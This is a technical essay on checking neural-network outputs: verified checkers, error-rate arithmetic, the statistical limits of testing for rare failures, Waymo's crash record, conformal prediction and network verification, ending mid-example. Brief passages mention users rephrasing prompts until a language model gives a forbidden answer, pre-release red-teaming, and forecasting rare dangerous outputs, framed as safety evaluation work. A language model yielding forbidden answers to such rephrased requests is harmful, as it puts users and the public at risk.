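# Checking the outputs of neural networks: verified algorithms, human review and the limits of testing

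## What a learned component is, and what a separate check can do

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples. Such networks find tumours in scans, help to steer cars, write software and search for mathematical proofs, but for most of this work nobody can prove that a given network will be right. Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by inspecting their output. A neural network can be given a similar check, which accepts or rejects each output before it is used. The checker can be a program, ideally one that somebody has proved correct, or a person. Depending on a few properties of the task and the check, this can turn a very unreliable network into a source of correct answers or make almost no difference.

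### A function with fitted numbers

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. In a neural network, the input is a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour). The first layer multiplies these by weights, which are numbers fitted during training, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, using its own weights. The last layer's results are the output, often one score for each possible answer.

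The network is a function $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Supervised training, the common form, starts from examples $(x_i, u_i)$, each an input with its right answer, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts $\theta$ until $h_\theta(x_i)$ is close to $u_i$ on most of them. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from aircraft, railway and car engineers, points out that data determine what a learned program does, whereas instructions determine what a conventional one does. An engineer can argue line by line that a conventional program meets its requirements. But a network's code performs much the same multiplications whatever the task, and everything specific to the task is in $\theta$.

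The numbers in $\theta$ fix the network's behaviour completely, but they are hard to interpret because they do not come in pieces with meanings. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review attempts to take networks apart and report that a single neuron (one of the sums in a layer) tends to respond to several kinds of feature. They write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanism it produces. Even a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after a fixed total, used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

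Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and with no means of running the network. Claude did some impressive arithmetic, working out, for instance, that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But it mistook a network that sorted satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and it labeled the output for trees "frog". These were mostly single runs with one model and no calculator, so they do not set a limit on what is possible.

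*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises more encouraging experiments by Takehi and colleagues at MIT. From the weights alone, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could name the video game that each of four small networks played, though it scored none out of four at spotting which language model had a habit of flattery. Network size seems to matter a good deal. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Liu and Yang saw Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and do worse at 3,457. Naming a network's task is also easier than finding its errors, since someone who knows that a network classifies satellite images still does not know which images it gets wrong.

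### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with known answers. Ahmed's 99.57% is a test result, meaning that the network misjudged about 35 of the 8,100 images kept back from training. This is good evidence about images drawn from the same source, but it doesn't prove that the network will judge the next image correctly. There are also too many possible images to test them all, since a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than $10^{7000}$ forms. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out decades ago that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none.

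*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program meets a written *specification* for every allowed input. The specification states precisely what counts as a correct or safe output. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, a complete, general-purpose operating system core that has been verified this way. Such proofs take a lot of work, though. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, cite a 1,000-line piece of a compiler (a program that translates other programs into executable form) whose proof ran to about 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year.

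The proof is also only as good as the specification. Suppose someone verifies a sorting program against the requirement that its output be in non-decreasing order. A program that ignores its input and prints a row of zeros would meet that requirement. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

For learned components, both halves are hard. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues list three obstacles: specifications are often missing, neurons lack the clear meaning that a program's variables have, and modern networks are far larger than the software that proof methods already struggle with. They add that failures in networks are so easy to find that no one can hope a given network is perfect. Researchers can prove narrower properties of some networks,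 but for most tasks worth giving to a network, they cannot prove that it is right on every input.

### Propose and check

Proving that one output is correct can be easier than proving that a network is always correct. For example, proving that a network solves every sudoku puzzle would be a research project, but a few lines of ordinary code can check one filled grid. The code confirms that the grid keeps the printed digits and that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. It works equally well no matter what produced the grid.

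The arrangement has an untrusted producer, which can be arbitrarily large and opaque, and a *checker*, which accepts or rejects each output before anything uses it. Namjoshi and Zuck describe this as transferring trust from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified one. In the schemes they study, the producer also supplies a certificate, which is extra data that makes the check simpler. The guarantee covers only the runs that happen, so it is weaker than a proof about all possible runs, but it is what most users want. A person can take the checker's place, but their error rates also need to be measured.

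The arrangement also needs a rule for what happens when the checker rejects an output. The system can ask the producer to try again, hand the case to a person or a slower method, or stop. This choice affects how well the system works. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed an AI agent that writes repairs for faults in real software, with a language model as the checker. When the agent had one attempt per fault and the system dropped every repair the checker rejected, the share of faults fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected repairs were good and nothing replaced them.

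A check can confirm that an answer is correct, as the sudoku checker does, or only that it stays within a limit, and people often confuse the two. If a network sets the dose on an insulin pump, nobody can write down the right dose for a given patient at a given minute, but a doctor can set a maximum dose, and a few lines of code can enforce it. A dose that passes this check is within the limit but may still be a poor one. Namjoshi and Zuck draw a similar distinction for ordinary software, between monitors that check a running program for specific faults and checks that establish full correctness.

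### The error rate among accepted outputs

Checkers make two kinds of mistake. A *false accept* passes a bad output and a *false reject* refuses a good one. Let $p$ be the share of the producer's outputs that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of right outputs that it rejects. Wrong outputs that get through make up a fraction $pm$ of everything produced, and right outputs that get through make up $(1-p)(1-f)$. Among accepted outputs, then, the wrong share is

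$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a producer is wrong 5% of the time, and a checker accepts $m = 20\%$ of wrong outputs and rejects $f = 10\%$ of correct ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and the checker accepts 100 of them. The other 9,500 are correct, and it accepts 8,550. About 1.2% of the 8,650 accepted outputs are therefore wrong, so a mediocre checker has cut the error rate by about a factor of four. It has also rejected 1,350 outputs, including 950 correct ones, which somebody has to deal with.

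The check multiplies the ratio of wrong to right outputs by $m/(1-f)$, here about 0.22. It helps only if wrong outputs pass less often than right ones ($m < 1-f$). Real checkers can come close to that limit. Iyengar found that language models judging answers to competition mathematics problems accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, the check would reduce a 5% error rate only to 2.8%.

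Retrying rejected cases increases the number of tasks that end with an answer, but it does not make the accepted answers more likely to be correct. In the example, one attempt yields a correct accepted answer on 85.5% of tasks, two attempts on 97.0%, and unlimited attempts on 98.8%. The remaining 1.2% are accepted errors, which more attempts would not remove. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for programs written by language models and checked with unit tests.

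That arithmetic assumes every task is equally hard, which makes retrying look more reliable than it is. The tasks that need a fifth attempt are mostly ones the producer nearly always gets wrong, so an answer that passes late is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each accepted error, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero.

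The value of $m$ depends on the producer as well as the checker. On a standard set of programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues still found more errors among the *accepted* programs of weaker models. Both results fit the formula, because a weak model's $p$ is so much larger. But upgrading the producer changes $m$, so the old estimate no longer applies.

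A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. In that case $m$ is zero, so the numerator, and with it the fraction, is zero for any $p$, provided the producer is sometimes right and the checker accepts some of its outputs.

| Producer's error rate $p$ | Wrong among accepted, $m=20\%$, $f=10\%$ | Wrong among accepted, $m=0$, $f=10\%$ | Average attempts per accepted output, $m=0$ |
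|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 18% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 96% | 0 | 111 |

A neural network that is wrong 99 times in 100 is slow but still usable if its outputs go through a checker that never accepts a wrong one, but it is useless if the checker accepts too many wrong outputs. Stroebl and colleagues give the program that checks formal mathematical proofs as their example of a checker that never accepts a wrong output.

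Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A checker is *complete* if it never rejects, or fails to decide, an output that meets the specification. Most useful checkers fall somewhat short of completeness, which leads to extra attempts or extra work for whoever handles the rejected cases.

The zero in the table means no violations of the specification, provided that the checker, compiler and hardware work correctly and the stated assumptions hold. Engineers call all of these, together with the specification, the *trusted base*. For the insulin pump, a sound check would prevent doses above the limit, but any share of the doses within the limit could still be bad.

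### Three questions to ask of any task

Whether a separate check is worth building comes down to three questions about the task:

1. Can anyone write down what a correct or safe output is?
2. Is checking an output easier than producing it?
3. Is there something safe to do after a rejection?

The specification for sudoku fits in a sentence. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raises the question of how to specify the opposite case, a component in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. No formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. Without a specification, "sound" has no meaning, and the remaining options are to limit some later action or rely on a person's judgement.

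Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it, about as much, or far more. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factorisation. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes to confirm a factorisation takes a split second, but finding them from their product is practically impossible. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, collects cases across the range. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, although proposing one takes only a moment.

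Theory does not settle whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Any checker can serve as a producer by trying candidates until one passes, so the difference in difficulty is the work of searching. Whether that search can be avoided is the open problem of P versus NP, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes. When a question has many right answers, checking can be harder than producing, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), because a producer needs to find only one right answer while a checker has to judge whatever answer it is given.

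Wei suggests making outputs easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. This works, but someone has to write the key or the tests, and the ease of checking answers with them does not make them easy to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that when language models list the acceptable answers, their errors are mostly omissions, which reviewers have trouble noticing because nothing on the page is wrong.

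The consequences of rejecting an output depend on the application. A sudoku program can safely return a blank grid, and a program that writes proofs can keep trying for hours. An aircraft in flight needs a command within a fraction of a second, so a checker that rejects the network's command is useful only if another command is ready, typically from a simpler fallback controller.

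## What testing can show about rare failures

When nobody can prove a network right and no sound checker exists for its outputs, engineers fall back on testing. They also test imperfect checkers. Usually the only way to estimate $m$, the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts, is to give it wrong outputs and count how many it accepts. Testing measures common failures well, but some failures are unacceptable even once in a million uses, and testing long enough to show that they are rarer than that may take longer than anyone can wait.

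### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large enough to push that chance below 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, so a tester who sees one can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest value the tester cannot reject solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

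$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the failure probability could still be 1%. Similarly, a checker that has rejected all 300 wrong outputs in a test could still have an $m$ of 1%. If the producer then makes a million errors, 10,000 of them might get through.

If the tester sees failures, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. In every case, the trials must be independent and resemble real use, and somebody must notice each failure.

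### A billion hours

The best-known target for rare failures comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in $10^9$ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that suggests this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

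In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli started from a requirement ten times stricter, a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

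Running tests faster than real time can greatly shorten testing for systems that receive inputs rarely. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer. Butler and Finelli find that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the slower system drops to 1.3 years. They regard this case as an exception, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and each answer also has to be checked.

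Testers normally fix the faults they find, but even if the resulting improvement continues steadily, reaching a very low failure rate can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the level their mission required. By this estimate, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates make the generous assumption that the trend continues far beyond the data.

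The waits between failures grow because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In another project they examined, the software averaged 289 time units between failures after 6,380 units of testing. It took 74,364 units of testing to raise that average to 1,054, so a less than fourfold improvement needed almost twelve times as much testing.

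### What a clean record should make someone believe

The rule of three rejects failure rates that would make a run without failures unlikely, but it does not give the probability of each remaining rate. Calculating those probabilities requires a *prior*, a statement of what the observer believed before the test, which the results then update.

Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no preference among failure rates $\lambda$, a so-called flat prior. If the system runs for a time $t_0$ without failing, the updated belief has density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. For any given $\lambda$, the chance of surviving a further time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over the updated belief gives

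$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and a 10% chance of another 9,000.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. So they ask how confident an observer would have to be before the test. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, an observer who puts that chance at 50% after the test had already put it at 45.8% before, so the test added only about four percentage points.

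That confidence could come from a development method with a good record, but such records are short. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, an observer who started with no view of the method should put the chance that the eleventh also succeeds at 11/12. The remaining 8% chance of falling short of the required reliability is far too high for a system whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

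Highly reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody can know beforehand that a system is this reliable. The guidance for airborne software that they quote deals with this problem by relying on good development practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

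A more satisfying solution is to require less reliability from the complex software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume a *probability of failure on demand* (the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed) below $10^{-4}$ for safety-critical software. Demonstrating a probability that low takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many shutdown systems. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection, although multiplying the failure rates of two systems is valid only if they fail independently.

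### Driverless miles

Cars provide much more evidence, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. If no one died, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles, or 3 divided by the death rate for human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

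Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could drive enough test miles before releasing its cars to the public to show that they are safe in terms of deaths.

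Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost exactly the mileage in their first calculation. The newest record it had published by late November 2026 covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

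| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Approximate count, Waymo against benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 |
| A death | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

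The first three rows contain enough crashes to support a clear statistical judgement. Chance is unlikely to explain even the serious-injury result, which rests on only about three crashes, because the 95% upper bound for three events is 7.8 and the benchmark predicts 58. Smaller subsets of the data provide weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but the benchmark predicts only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles driven there. A car no safer than the average human driver would have about a 15% chance of recording none.

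Deaths remain out of reach. Waymo writes that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result and therefore does not report them separately. A rough comparison with the national rate shows how far off it is:

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to get below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
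| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even a perfect record would fall just short. The comparison is also crude. The national figure counts deaths on all kinds of road, while Waymo counts its vehicles' crashes on city streets, and the company advises against using a national benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculated their 8.8 billion miles with a normal approximation, which is fine for 96 deaths but poor for a handful. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes several mileage estimates for this reason and proposes a criterion for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

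Waymo's June 2026 post covered just over 220 million miles through March, and the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would reach 435 million in spring 2027 but would need about 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion. The cars drove these miles after release, with paying passengers or between fares, so Kalra and Paddock's point about the time before release still applies.

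Waymo's favourable injury figures apply to particular conditions. The company leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has too few miles on them, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that its cars use roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police, but it makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons a little unfavourable to its cars.

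### Getting more from the same data

Several methods can draw stronger conclusions from a limited number of tests. Each adds an assumption, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

**Conservative Bayesian inference** addresses the difficulty of choosing a prior. The assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the system contains no faults at all, and then assumes the worst about everything else. If the assessor gives probability $\theta$ to perfection and puts the remaining belief on a failure probability $p$, the chance of failure on the next trial after $n$ clean ones is

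$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,p(1-p)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The worst choice of $p$ is close to $1/n$. With $\theta = 0.9$, the chance of failure is then about $0.04/n$, compared with about $1/n$ for a flat prior. Reducing it to $10^{-9}$ per hour takes 40 million hours without a failure instead of a billion, but that is still about 4,500 years.

The 90% confidence needs evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design. Since a network is unlikely to be perfect, this form of the argument suits a small checker better than the network it checks. An assessor can instead claim 90% confidence that the network's failure probability is below some small value, but then no amount of testing can justify claiming a probability lower than that value.

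**Importance sampling** tests likely failure conditions more often than they occur in ordinary use, then corrects the measured failure rate to account for this. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian on an unlit road in heavy rain on one trip in 10,000, and its network fails in one such encounter in 1,000. Those failures occur on one trip in 10 million, so a tester would need about a billion ordinary trips to see 100 of them. A tester who simulated only these encounters would see about 100 failures in 100,000 runs, and could divide the measured rate by 10,000 to get the rate per trip. In general, if ordinary use produces input $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the test produces it with probability $Q(x)$, the tester weights each failure on $x$ by $P(x)/Q(x)$.

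The tester has to know how common the difficult situations are, and the simulator has to be realistic. A bigger danger is that the network fails in a situation nobody thought to sample. If it also fails when a low sun shines through a wet windscreen, and the test never includes that, the estimated failure rate will be too low and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

**Adaptive stress testing** uses an algorithm to search for failures in a simulator. The algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft, and earns a reward for causing a failure through a likely sequence of them. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It gives engineers specific failures to study and an estimate of how likely each sequence is. But the search can miss failures, so it does not give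 the total probability of failure, and finding none does not show that none exist.

Engineers can also model how a whole system behaves. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network with more than two million parameters estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The researchers built a probability model of how the true position changes from moment to moment, tuned it on simulated runs, and used it to calculate the chance that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline. During a mission, a fall in this probability can prompt someone to intervene. The calculation depends on the simulator and on the structure of the probability model, so it cannot replace billions of hours of experience.

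Waymo has used simulation in another way, to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its researchers put the company's software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it cannot reveal kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

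### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a neural network's single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. For example, a network that reads skin images might return "benign mole or melanoma" when it cannot distinguish the two. The method does not correct the network's errors.

The method needs $n$ calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. Each case gets a score for how badly the network did on it, such as one minus the probability the network gave to the right answer. If the next case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the scores stand in order. To limit errors to a share $a$, the user takes the calibration score in place

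$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, and includes every answer whose own score is no larger. With 999 calibration cases and $a = 10\%$, that is the 900th score. The right answer for a new case then falls in the set at least 90% of the time, however bad the network is. A bad network just produces large sets.

The formula works only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, which requires at least $1/a - 1$ calibration cases. An error level of 5% needs 19 cases, and an error level of one in a billion needs about a billion. With fewer cases, only the set containing every possible answer carries the guarantee. The rule of three has much the same limit, because both methods rely only on a sample of cases.

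The guarantee is also an average over cases. Suppose the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with light skin, who make up 90% of all patients, but for only 45% of the rest. The overall figure is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds, but a doctor who relies on it for a patient in the smaller group would be badly misled. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this for groups that someone has identified and has enough data on. However many groups are used, the guarantee is still an average within each group and doesn't apply to an individual patient.

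### Rare behaviour in language models

A company may test a language model on thousands of prompts before the model answers billions. By the rule of three, a model that gives no dangerous answers in a test of 10,000 prompts could still give up to 300,000 per billion. But a language model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because it assigns a probability to every possible output. A tester can therefore often learn how close the model came to a bad answer even when it gave a good one.

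*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict rare failures. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability that the model shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Two prompts with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion would both look safe in an ordinary test, but the difference matters here because the highest probabilities in a sample show how quickly the tail of the distribution thins out. The researchers fit a curve to these highest probabilities and extend it to predict the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times the size of the one they tested.

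This is probably the most practical of the methods for language models, since it needs no knowledge of what the bad prompts look like. It assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the tested range and that users send the same mix of prompts as the testers. It would miss a separate cluster of very dangerous prompts that were too rare to appear in the test.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton study a more controlled version of the problem. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight precisely defined distributions of input text, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of the target tokens, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method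 could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually produce no examples of the target.

One family of methods, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and then corrected for the search. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extended it to the rare event. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still want better methods of the second kind, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, and some failures may be too hard to find. Their models were tiny by current standards, and nobody has an exact distribution for what real users type, so the experiment does not show that anyone can estimate such probabilities for a deployed model.

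### When the test no longer resembles use

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet. Bensalem and colleagues write the probability of failure on demand as

$$\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ is the right one, the term in bold is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, and $O(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ comes up in use. The last factor, which engineers call the operational profile, belongs to the world and not to the network. Suppose a network misreads half of all scenes with snow and nothing else. In a city where snow appears in one scene in 100,000, it fails once in 200,000 scenes. In a city where snow appears in one scene in ten, the same network with the same weights fails once in 20.

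Writing about ordinary software in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Restricting a system to the conditions it was tested in helps, provided the system can detect when it is outside them.

Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new system, so the count of failure-free trials starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that the only way they know to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure. Retraining a network can be a much larger change, since it can alter every weight at once. Asaadi and colleagues note that changes to a learned component can invalidate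 a previously accepted safety argument.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. The company reasonably explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for statistics, and researchers have long pooled data this way for features such as automatic emergency braking. The combined record shows that the service as a whole has been safe, and it supports some trust in the process that approves new releases. But it could easily fail to reveal a single bad release. A release with ten times the fleet's usual rate of serious-injury crashes would more likely than not have no such crash if it drove 5 million miles before Waymo replaced it. Waymo tests each release separately before putting it on the road, without relying on the crash record.

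People who want the system to fail are the hardest case, because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose a malware filter wrongly lets through one email in a trillion. Testing would almost certainly miss the flaw, and for ordinary mail it would hardly matter. But an attacker who finds that email can send it a million times, and the filter will fail every time. Similarly, some users of language models rephrase a request until the model gives a forbidden answer, then share the successful wording online.

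Hiring people to attack the system before release finds some of the inputs that make it fail. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the next attacker may be more skilled or try something else. A bound that holds against an attacker has to cover every input the attacker could choose. Random sampling can contribute to such a bound in special cases, such as randomised smoothing, which limits the effect of small changes to a single input.

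## Proving properties of the network itself

A guarantee that covers every input, including those an attacker would pick, requires a proof. Such a proof is feasible for some networks because a trained network is a fixed formula, which a program can analyze without evaluating it on each input.

Whoever wants the proof chooses a region $X$ of inputs and a property $P$ of outputs. The task is to show that

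$$P(h_\theta(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X,$$

or to find a *counterexample*, an input in $X$ whose output violates $P$. For a drone, $X$ might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and $P$ might require the network to order a turn. For an image classifier, $X$ usually contains one known image and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and $P$ requires the label to stay the same. Researchers call this *local robustness*. They care about it because changes too small for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer.

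A program that attempts such proofs is called a *verifier*. As with checkers, a sound verifier never gives a proof of a false property, and a complete verifier always reaches an answer.

### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every sum in the network, layer by layer. Take a network with one input $x$, two neurons and one output:

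$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, and the property is $y \le 1.5$.

1. The first neuron receives $x$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$. Replacing negative values with zero puts $a$ in $[0, 1]$.
2. The second neuron receives $-x$, which also lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $b$ is in $[0, 1]$ too.
3. The output is the sum of the two, so $y$ lies in $[0, 2]$.

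The upper bound is above 1.5, so the method fails to prove the property. But the property is true, since this network computes the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although $a$ reaches 1 only when $x = 1$, and $b$ only when $x = -1$. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

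*Branch and bound* tightens the result by splitting the problem into cases. Here it is enough to split on whether the first neuron is on or off:

- If it is on, $x$ is in $[0, 1]$, so $a$ is in $[0, 1]$ and $b$ is 0. The output is in $[0, 1]$.
- If it is off, $x$ is in $[-1, 0]$, so $a$ is 0 and $b$ is in $[0, 1]$. The output is again in $[0, 1]$.

The two cases cover the whole region, and 1 is below 1.5, so this is a proof. On a larger network, the verifier splits one neuron, recalculates the bounds, drops the cases that are now settled and splits the rest again. Once it has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is linear and a standard algorithm can settle the case exactly, so the method is complete for networks of this type, given enough time.

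Good verifiers also bound values with sloping lines instead of flat ranges. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, $a$ is never above $(x+1)/2$ and $b$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds the two lines, $x$ cancels and the sum is exactly 1, so $a + b$ is at most 1 and the property is proved without splitting. On most real networks, lines also leave gaps between the bounds and the true values, so the best tools combine them with branch and bound.

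### Why exact answers are expensive

A network with $n$ such neurons has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. A verifier can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, but deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

A counterexample to a claimed property of a network is easy to confirm, since running the network on it is enough. But finding one is at least as hard as a large family of well-known search problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "$A$ or not $B$ or $C$".

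Anyone can turn such a list into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the condition above becomes the neuron

$$\max(0,\ 1 - A - (1-B) - C),$$

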